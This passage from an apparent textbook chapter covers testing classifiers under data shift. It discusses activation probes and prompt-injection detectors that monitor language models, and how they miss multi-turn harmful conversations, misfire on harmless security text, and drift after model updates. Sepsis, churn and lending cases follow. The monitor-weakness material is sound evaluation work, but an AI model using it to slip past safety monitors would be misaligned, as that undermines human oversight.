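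A probe that passes a test with long documents still needs a test with long conversations, which are a different problem. In one test set, the harmful purpose became clear only over several turns. The probes' training data included conversations of this kind, but the windowed probe still missed 26% of those in the test set and the attention probe missed 36%. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

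Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the best validation score. Across probe designs, this lowered test error by a median of only 0.3 points compared with using the seed with the median validation score. Changing the design lowered test error from 6.4% to 2.5%.

Combining a probe with a language model also helped. The probe decides the cases where its score is very low or very high and passes the rest to the language model. Passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. A combination that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone still had a lower error than it did. However, the error bars are wide, and the team warns against reading much into the ranking of the best methods.

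### Harmless text about security

Some safety classifiers are built to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions an application has given its language model. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested several of these detectors on ordinary and changed test data. They trained three themselves: a logistic regression on words and word pairs, and two pretrained language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. All three take text as input, not a model's internal vectors.

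Their main score on the ordinary test set was F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of injections caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also collected 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system instructions and model behaviour. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions and wrote the other 600 for the test. For another set, they put such prompts into new formats, such as a field in a data file. The results below use a threshold of 0.5, and the two networks' figures are averages over five seeds.

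| Test | Words and word pairs | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set, F1 | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Ordinary test set, false alarms | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Security-related prompts from public collections, false alarms | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| Security-related prompts written for the test, false alarms | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| Harmless prompts in new formats, false alarms | 79.2% | 78.3% | 81.1% |

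DeBERTa, the best detector on the ordinary test set, wrongly flags nearly a third of the security-related prompts from public collections. The harmless prompts in the last row came from the security-related set, and many would have caused a false alarm anyway, so that row doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

Shire and Kim point out that these rates describe difficult groups of prompts, not typical traffic. A team can estimate the effect on its own traffic with a weighted average. If 2% of an application's harmless messages resemble the public security-related prompts and the rest resemble the ordinary test set, DeBERTa will flag about 1.8% of all harmless messages. At a security company where half the harmless messages resemble those prompts, it will flag about 16%.

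F1 also falls when injections become rarer, because it depends partly on precision. Injections made up 53% of the ordinary test set, and DeBERTa's scores there imply that it caught about 98.7% of them. If only 1% of real messages are injections, the same detector raises about 99 true alarms and 123 false ones per 10,000 messages. Its precision is then 45%, and its F1 falls from 0.988 to about 0.61.

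Moving the threshold hardly reduces the false alarms. With one seed, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore lower the share flagged by only about 5 percentage points. Shire and Kim searched all thresholds and found none, for any detector or seed, that kept F1 at 0.95 or more and false alarms on the public prompts at 10% or less. The lowest false-alarm rate that DeBERTa could reach averaged 22.6%.

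The threshold varied greatly with the seed. Choosing it by F1 on validation data gave values from 0.01 to 0.904 for five copies of DeBERTa, although their F1 scores on the ordinary test set were almost the same. When nearly all scores lie close to 0 or 1, almost any threshold gives the same F1, so validation data is little help in choosing one.

Shire and Kim then added harmless examples worded like injections to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the test but left many on the prompts from public collections. A repaired detector, like a classifier trained on darkened pictures, needs to be tested on data from a source that wasn't used to repair it.

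New subjects caused other errors. On code, DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of injections and raised few false alarms. On legal text, it caught 99% but flagged 25% of the harmless prompts, with large differences between seeds. A single F1 score for new subjects would have combined these failures, although more examples of injections would help with the first and more harmless legal text with the second.

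### A simulated model update

A team testing its probe can collect or write new traffic, but it can't test on the language model's next version, which doesn't exist yet. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated model updates by altering the vectors that a classifier receives. They ran 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, through two language models. For each comment they kept the last token's vector, called its embedding, and rescaled it to length 1. They then standardised each coordinate by subtracting its training-data average and dividing by its standard deviation, and trained a logistic regression on the result.

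This classifier had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. The researchers froze it and altered the test embeddings in three ways, which they call drift:

- Gaussian drift adds separate random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
- Directional drift adds the same vector of length σ to every embedding.
- Subspace drift applies one approximate rotation by an angle of σ × 90 degrees to every embedding.

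After applying each of the three kinds of drift, they rescaled every embedding back to length 1. They report that AUC barely fell when σ was below 0.01 but was near 0.50, or chance, when σ was above 0.02. At the largest σ, AUC was between about 0.46 and 0.52 for all three kinds of drift.

Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. This is plausible for large random changes. Noise can turn a score of 3 into −3, which reverses the answer but leaves the classifier just as confident. A team that monitors only average confidence could easily miss such a failure. (The exact figures don't quite agree. An accuracy of 51.7% means 48.3% errors, and 72% of those is about 35% of all comments, whereas the paper reports that 38.4% were confident errors.)

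Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model to a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, so size or other differences between the models could explain the result.

### The size of the simulated shift

Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, or 2% of the embedding's length. For Gaussian drift this is wrong. The embeddings of their smaller model have 896 coordinates, and adding independent noise to each one produces a vector of length

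0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

Random noise in 896 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the original embedding. With σ = 0.02 in each coordinate, the noise has a length of about 0.60, so it turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. A typical coordinate of that embedding is only 1/√896, or 0.033, so the noise is more than half as large as the numbers it alters. To turn the embedding by 1 degree, σ would have to be about 0.0006.

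The same σ produces very different angles for the three kinds of drift:

| Drift | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 31° | 77° |
| Directional | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Subspace | 1.8° | 13.5° |

The figure of about 1 degree fits directional drift, where the whole added vector has length 0.02. The mistake comes from treating the size of the noise in one coordinate as that of the total change.

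The explanation that Sahoo and colleagues give for the collapse has a related problem. They divide the square of a typical score, which they take to be 1, by the variance that the noise adds to the score. Assuming that the classifier's weight vector has length √896, they get

1 / (896 × 0.02²) ≈ 2.79

They state that classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3. But at a ratio of 2.79, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.6, so a score of 1 would keep its sign about 95% of the time. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, this noise lowers an AUC of 0.87 only to about 0.81.

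The calculation also leaves out the standardisation. The coordinates' standard deviations typically can't exceed 0.033, so dividing by them turns noise of 0.02 into noise of about 0.6 or more. With the same assumed weights, the noise in the score is then about 18 instead of 0.6, and AUC falls to about 0.52. The collapse under Gaussian drift is therefore believable, but it happens when the noise turns the embeddings by 31 degrees. Under the same assumptions, noise that really turned them by 1 degree would lower AUC from 0.87 to about 0.83.

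The collapse under directional drift is much harder to explain. Adding a fixed vector v changes each score from w · z + b to

w · (z + σv) + b = (w · z + b) + σ(w · v)

The last term is the same for every comment, so it doesn't change their order by score, which is all that AUC depends on. Standardisation doesn't alter this, because it subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every comment. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 affects comments slightly differently, but at σ = 0.02 the embeddings' lengths typically differ by less than 0.1%, so rescaling should reorder only comments with nearly equal scores.

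A fixed vector could still push most scores over the threshold, which would bring accuracy close to 50% and produce many confident errors, but it can't easily bring AUC to 0.50. The program may have drawn a new vector for every comment without scaling it to length 1, which would make directional drift the same as Gaussian drift. Or it may have paired the altered embeddings with the wrong labels. Running the program on a few comments and printing the angles, the added vectors and the labels would probably reveal the cause.

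Even a correct simulation wouldn't show what a model update does. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of drift in real updates first among their "critical unknowns", and they caution that real updates may change embeddings differently. The experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the simulation probably understates the danger. As with filters for X-rays, the simulated severity needs to correspond to a change that can happen. A team can establish this by running the same texts through two released versions of a model and comparing the embeddings.

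### What real updates did

Real model updates often damage probes, but rarely as badly as in the simulation. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then altered the models in twelve common ways and scored the probes again without retraining them, across 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and seed.

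Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save money, lowered AUC by a median of only 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the method. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, lowered it by a median of 0.037. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the LoRA cases and ended below 0.70 in 14%. Fine-tuning a quantised model caused drops of at least 0.05 more often, in 54% of cases.

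The drop in AUC depended as much on the task as on the update. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for detecting private information and in 8% for detecting requests that should be refused. In a smaller check, probes retrained on the new vectors recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the vectors still contained most of the information needed for classification after an update.

A probe can also fail in use while its AUC stays almost the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then switched to another public version of the language model without changing the probe or threshold. The table shows six of their 18 main comparisons. The first three rows use different prompts from the last three, so the shares of harmful prompts caught aren't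 comparable between them.

| Change of model | False alarm rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
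| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |

The largest rise in false alarms was from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. After Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe raised almost no false alarms but caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so a test based on AUC would have passed them all. As with the brighter X-rays, the cause is that every score moves in roughly the same direction while the threshold stays the same.

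Shire and Kim could explain most of these changes with two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores on the new model. These numbers accounted for the change in the false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 preregistered comparisons, but in only 17 of the 22 where the rate had really changed.

These two numbers also measure the severity of a model change better than the angle between probe directions does. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* measures the angle between the directions that best separate safe from unsafe prompts in an old and a new model, and Shire and Kim cite its finding that this angle poorly predicts whether a probe still works. To simulate an update before it arrives, a team can run the same harmless prompts through several past versions of its model, record how much the average and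 spread of the scores changed, and apply changes of that size to the current scores. This gives a realistic range for the false alarm rate, but it can't show whether the classifier will get worse at ranking unsafe prompts above harmless ones, as classifiers did in Duan's experiments.

### A retest at each update

A simulation helps a team prepare, but the new model has to exist before anyone can test the probe on it. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier at every update. Duan recommends retesting it by default after fine-tuning and making a cheaper spot check after quantisation. Retesting first makes more sense, because some updates do no harm and a retrained probe needs a test anyway. The work can follow this order:

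1. Keep a fixed set of labelled prompts with their scores on the current model. It should include short and long prompts, conversations, and harmless text on sensitive subjects, because the Gemini probes and the injection detectors failed on some of these groups and not on others.

2. Run the same prompts through the new model exactly as users will meet it. In three of the later updates that Shire and Kim tested, the standard text placed around each prompt changed along with the weights, and this could move the scores too.

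3. Apply the old probe and threshold, and measure false alarms and missed harmful prompts for each group. AUC belongs in the report too, because it shows whether a new threshold could solve the problem.

4. If AUC has held but the false alarm rate has moved, set a new threshold from the scores of stored harmless prompts. In nine comparisons, this brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

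5. If AUC has fallen, repair or retrain the probe, then set the threshold again.

6. Check the result on prompts that played no part in steps 4 and 5, and release the new model only if the classifier meets its original requirement.

Testing against such a low false alarm target takes many harmless prompts. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a test with 1,000 harmless prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, and one with 5,000 has a margin of about 0.3. A company that wants separate limits for long conversations and legal text needs enough harmless prompts of each kind.

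For step 5, Duan tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs prompts through both the old and the new model and fits a formula that converts the new vectors into approximations of the old ones, so that the old probe can use them. The repair met Duan's standard in all 111 cases that needed it, but that standard was lenient, requiring only that the repair recover half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried the same idea with two ways of fitting the formula, and one of them left the false alarm rate at the old threshold off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. A team that repairs a probe this way therefore still has to set a new threshold.

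A company that gets its language model from a supplier may not control when the model is updated. It can ask for early access to the new version, or keep the old version running until it finishes retesting. Traffic can change at any time, even without an update. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes alarms for such changes that don't need labels.

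## Hospital alerts and customer predictions after release

A company can schedule a retest when it knows that its language model is about to change, but many other changes come without warning, such as a new disease, a failed database job, or an advertisement that attracts a different sort of customer. The labels needed to detect the damage may not be available for months. One widely used hospital classifier failed twice, and a test before use could have caught only the first failure.

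### A weakness that another hospital could have found

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Many American hospitals keep their medical records in software from Epic Systems. That software includes a classifier, the Epic Sepsis Model, that scores each patient every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

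In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63. An alert multiplied the odds that a patient had sepsis by about 1.9, compared with 18 for the invented disease classifier. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could help most.

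Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap comes from the labels. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who says Epic's analysis isn't wrong but defines sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and also dated the onset of sepsis differently. The study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from these choices rather than from differences in patients.

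Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed.

Any hospital could have run this test before showing alerts to nurses. The first version of the model used the same coefficients everywhere, so a hospital only had to compute scores for its own patients and compare them with its own diagnoses. It couldn't safely have relied on Michigan's result, because performance varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level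 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

### A disease with no training data

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. To measure how far the number had risen, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, counting at most one per patient per day. Each row of the table gives daily figures for the week beginning on the date shown.

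| Days after the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains at most part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 patients gone by day 21 would have caused an alert, the 953 old alerts would have amounted to 14.4% of the remaining patients, not 20.5%. A tester could have simulated the loss of surgical patients in 2019 by removing them from old records. The additional 410 alerts a day came from a change among the remaining patients, and no developer had data on COVID-19 then.

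In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious and say the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The 24-hospital study can't confirm that the alerts were spurious because it didn't measure accuracy. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients in real danger. Wong and colleagues note that even correct alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of resources, and that sepsis procedures designed for bacterial infections may not suit COVID-19.

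Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. It uses decision trees trained on local data and a newer clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, the model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Precision remained low and the number of alerts remained high. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 but a precision of only 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

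Local training addresses the differences between hospitals that worsened the first version's performance. Each hospital then has its own classifier and must test it separately, just as copies trained with different random seeds need separate tests. Local records, like the first version's training data, contain no cases of diseases that have yet to appear.

### Why some changes stay hidden until use

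New diseases are rare, but Finlayson and colleagues list many everyday causes of data shift. A routine update to the records software can change how it defines a variable. A more sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein that doctors use to detect heart damage, changes what a detectable result means. A city hospital may take over rural practices and start treating their patients. After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in to be checked.

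A team can write this list before release, but it can't know which of these events will happen, when, or how large their effects will be. Accurate labels would show the size of the effects, but they often arrive late. A bank may learn of a fraud only through a chargeback, and an online shop may wait a year to learn that a customer has left.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American retailer that wanted to predict churn. It counted a new customer as churned if they made no further purchase for a year. The classifier used 368 features from the customer's first 30 days.

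In September 2013, the company trained the classifier on people who had first bought something between January and September 2012. It couldn't use later customers because a year hadn't passed since their first purchase. It then applied the classifier to people who joined between October 2013 and February 2014. But in October 2012, just after the last training customers joined, the company had made the largest change in its marketing by launching a "buy one, get two free" campaign. Its previous discounts had never exceeded 20%.

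A neural network's AUC fell from 0.729 on customers from before the campaign to 0.676 on those from after it. For XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees, AUC fell from 0.736 to 0.686. Both classifiers lost more than a fifth of their advantage over chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. Duan and colleagues give the drop as about 7%, which is its share of the original AUC.

The new customers differed from the old ones, and the relationship between their behaviour and churn had also changed. A large discount offered by email pointed towards churn in a model trained on old customers, but towards staying in one trained on new customers. This is indirect evidence of how the customers behaved, because it compares what two models learned. The season may also have contributed, since the old customers joined between January and September and the new ones joined over the Christmas period.

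The company could have looked for warning signs without waiting for the missing labels. By September 2013 it had recorded the features of nearly a year's worth of customers who joined after the campaign began, and it could have compared those features with the training data. It also knew some outcomes early, because a customer who buys again hasn't churned. It could have compared customers who joined before and after the campaign began by the share who made a second purchase within 90 days.

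### Alarms on unlabelled data

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, studied how to use such tests on images, whose thousands of pixel values make direct comparison difficult. The method that worked best overall compares the classifier's outputs instead:

1. Run the classifier on old and new images, and keep the probability it gives to each class.
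2. For each class, find the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, or KS, statistic.
3. Raise an alarm if any class has a p-value below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. The division allows for the number of tests.

They tried this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated, moved and enlarged images, made adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and removed part of one class. Each change affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The table shows how often the test detected a shift, averaged over the kinds of shift.

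| Size of the shift | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Removing images of one class was among the hardest changes to detect, and the test caught it only 40% of the time with 1,000 images. This is understandable, since removing a tenth of the images in one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share only from 10% to about 9.1%.

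An alarm doesn't mean that a shift is harmful. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't drop. The test also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes slant slightly differently. More data makes harmless alarms more likely. With two samples of 100 scores, a single KS test at the 5% level detects a gap of about 0.19 or more between their cumulative distributions. With two samples of 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.02.

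Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest following up by training a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then having a person label the few it most confidently classifies as new. If the original classifier gets many of them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. The shop would still have had to wait until the customers' year ended to get such labels.

The opposite error, missing a real change, is also possible. If the inputs stay the same but their relationship to the labels changes, the classifier's outputs also stay the same, and no test on unlabelled data can detect the change. The shop would probably have received an alarm about its new mix of customers, but not about the reversed effect of discounts.

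*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) adapts the KS test to continuously monitor classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift and took the 97th percentile of the highest KS statistics from each stream. Across 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the monitor raised a valid alarm in 86.8%. An alarm was valid only if it came after the shift began and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

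The shifted streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts, while the earlier scores came from harmless ones, so even a perfect classifier would set off this alarm. If a classifier correctly flags 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, replacing harmless prompts with harmful ones raises the flagged share from 1% to 95%, while accuracy falls only from 99% to 95%. If a new kind of harmful prompt instead receives the same scores as harmless text, accuracy falls sharply but the alarm does not go off. Leong states that the experiment measures detection of changed scores, "not of accuracy degradation".

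The monitor also raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on varied production traffic until Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. A team should therefore choose its threshold using ordinary traffic with its usual variety.

A daily count of sepsis alerts is a simpler monitor of the same type. Before the pandemic, 8.5% to 9.6% of patients in the 24 hospitals had an alert on a given day. An alarm set just above that range would have gone off in the second week after the first case, when the share reached 10.6%. The hospitals would still have had to review patients' records to learn whether the alerts were wrong.

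### Two causes of the same recorded change

When an alarm signals a change in the data, the team needs to know how much the change matters and whether to fix something. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* proposes repeating stress tests while the classifier is in use, with the severity of the simulated shift based on current data. The team applies the change it has observed to older, labelled data and scores the classifier on the result.

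This requires knowing what caused the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a music service predicts churn from listening activity. In the old data, 80% of users are active and 10% of those churn, while the other 20% are inactive and half of those churn. The classifier predicts churn for every user with zero recorded activity, which makes it 82% accurate. Later, 60% of users have zero recorded activity.

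If these users really have stopped listening, accuracy is now 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. But the recorded activity would be the same if the database had failed to match half of the users with their listening records and entered zero for them. In that case, 40% of all users are active people whom the classifier treats as inactive, and it is right about only 10% of them, so accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 50%.

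Importance weighting gives 66% either way. In the researchers' demonstration on real churn data, its F1 estimate was off by 0.01 when users' behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the database match had failed. Optimal transport, which pairs new cases with similar old ones and copies their labels, had the opposite weakness, with an error of 0.05 for the failed match and 0.41 for the change in behaviour.

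### Reproducing the change on labelled data

The method treats a change in the population and a fault in the pipeline separately. It has five steps:

1. Record how the pipeline produced each feature, and compare these records between the old and new data to find faults.
2. Reproduce each fault on the old cases, without changing their labels.
3. Estimate the population change from features that no fault has affected, and weight the old cases to match it.
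4. Run the classifier on the altered cases and compute its weighted score. This estimates current performance.
5. Undo one fault, keep everything else as it is now, and compute the score again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

The researchers define the first two steps for six common faults:

| Fault | What the team records | How it reproduces the fault |
|---|---|---|
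| A field goes missing | Whether the field is empty | Empty it in more of the old cases, then fill it in as the pipeline would |
| A match between tables fails | Whether the match succeeded | Do the same for every feature from that table |
| A stored summary is out of date | The age of the summary | Replace it with an equally old one |
| New events arrive late | The length of the delay | Remove the latest events and recompute the features |
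| A conversion rule changes | Values before and after conversion | Convert the old values as the new rule does |
| Part of the pipeline gets a new version | The version used for each case | Recompute features with the current mix of versions |

For the first fault, the team must allow for values that were already missing. If age was missing in 10% of the old cases and is missing in 60% of the new ones, the team deletes it from 5/9 of the old cases that have it.

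The music service can use the same records to separate the two causes when they occur together. Suppose 40% of users are now inactive and the match fails for a random half of all users. Recorded activity is then zero for 70% of all users, but for only 40% of those whose match succeeded, which is the true share of inactive users. The service reweights the old cases so that 40% are inactive, then sets activity to zero for a random half of all the cases. The classifier's estimated accuracy is 50%, and repairing the match would raise it to 74%, a gain of 24 points. Without the reweighting, the service would have estimated a gain of 32 points.

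### How accurate the estimates were

The researchers tested the method on 12 benchmark data sets and three others that cover churn at a real music service, the length of taxi trips and loan defaults. The data already contained differences between groups or periods, and they added the faults. They knew the true labels, so they could measure the error of each estimate. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

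| Estimate | Benchmark sets | Churn | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old accuracy, unchanged | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting on all features | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both causes usually gave the smallest error for the other faults and measures too. One exception was F1 on loan defaults with missing values, where assuming that nothing had changed worked best.

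The remaining errors can still be too large for the estimates to guide a decision. For churn, the estimated AUC was off by 5.5 to 6.6 points on average, depending on the type of fault. That is slightly more than the drop at the online shop after its campaign, so such an estimate couldn't reliably reveal a drop of that size.

Weighting the old cases to match the current population reduced the average error in the estimated effect of repairs for every combination of data, fault type and measure. With missing values in the churn data, repairs changed F1 by 3.3 points on average. The weighted estimates of this change were off by 1.6 points, about half the size of the effect, and the unweighted estimates by 2.4. On the benchmark sets, the weighted estimates were off by about a third of the effect.

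A team won't always find every fault. When four faults occurred at once, the method's estimates improved with each one identified. With only one identified, the method estimated current performance with a lower average error than importance weighting in every data set.

The researchers also simulated 12 weeks of use for the churn classifier, with five faults and labels that arrived after 37 days. In week 6, many users were not matched with their profiles, but repairing this would have gained little. Correcting the payment types offered the largest gain. In week 9, the method correctly identified fixing the currency units as the best repair. Without the population weights, that repair seemed slightly harmful. In week 12, replacing the outdated activity data would have lowered F1, because the loss in recall would have outweighed the gain in precision. A team that repaired whatever had changed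 most would have chosen badly in week 6 and might have made the classifier worse in week 12.

### What the method assumes

In week 8, the classifier's performance fell sharply and the method missed it. The churn rate had almost doubled in a week, and the researchers couldn't establish why. The weighting assumes that users with similar values for the unaffected features otherwise behave as before. At the online shop, the method could have reproduced the new mix of customers, but it would have kept the old link between large discounts and churn.

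The method also needs old data that cover the new cases, as any reweighting does, so it couldn't have represented COVID-19 patients in April 2020. It is better suited to problems such as a software update that changes how a hospital records a variable, provided the hospital knows which variable changed and has kept the original values.

The main experiments assumed that the team had correctly identified every fault and recorded what it needed. The researchers tested what happens when some faults go unnoticed, but not when a team blames the wrong one. The missing values in the experiments also occurred at random. If a database match failed mainly for new users, the users whose match succeeded would no longer represent the population, and the weights would be wrong. The researchers say the method still needs testing on real incidents in working systems.

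### When labels finally arrive

Once the delayed labels arrive, the team can check its estimates and find out which groups lost the most accuracy. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for such groups. The team first sets the smallest group size it cares about and the largest loss it will accept. It then tests separately for losses caused by a change in the inputs and losses caused by a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs. If it finds either kind, it runs a second round of tests to identify variables that could explain the loss.

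Teams can also stress test the next version on newly labelled cases that they keep out of training. For example, they can use hospital records from spring 2020 to see how a sepsis model behaves when a new infection fills the wards.

For sepsis, a hospital can get some labels early by having doctors review a random sample of records. At a precision of about 12%, reviewing 100 alerts gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large change. Missed cases are harder to track. At Michigan, 5.4% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis, so reviewing 100 of them would find only about five cases. The hospital would need to review many more, or oversample patients whose scores were just below the threshold and give them less weight in the estimate.

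## Lending decisions: when the classifier changes the data

Researchers call a change in the data a performative shift when it happens only because people are using a classifier. The pandemic's effect on hospital wards was not a performative shift, because the wards would have filled whether or not anyone used a sepsis model.

Suppose a bank has a new rule that computes a score from an applicant's finances and approves everyone above a cutoff. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The bank tests the rule on the records of 1,000 people it once lent to without using any score. The rule would have approved 400 of them, of whom 20 defaulted, a rate of 5%. The bank then starts using the rule, and the cutoff becomes known. The next 1,000 applicants are like the earlier borrowers, except that 60 who will default raise their scores above the cutoff without becoming better able to repay, for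 example by borrowing from a relative for a week to make their savings look larger. The rule now approves 460 people, of whom 80 default, a rate of 17.4%. If each repaid loan earns 100 and each default costs 1,000, the bank expected a profit of 18,000 but loses 42,000.

The test result was correct for the old borrowers, but they had no reason to respond to a rule the bank wasn't yet using. A larger test set would have had the same problem. The bank could have simulated the change by counting each of the 20 approved defaulters four times, but it couldn't have known from its records to use four rather than one or ten.

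Something similar happened in Colombia, where households needed a certain score to qualify for social welfare programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a jump appeared in the distribution of scores at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the scoring algorithm. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. They attribute it to corruption, so people other than the applicants can also respond to a rule.

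A bank can look for the same sign without waiting for repayments. If approvals rise from 400 in one group of 1,000 applicants to 460 in the next, that should attract attention, because chance alone would rarely change the number by more than about 43. The count can't show whether the additional approved applicants have improved their finances or disguised them.

### The distribution map

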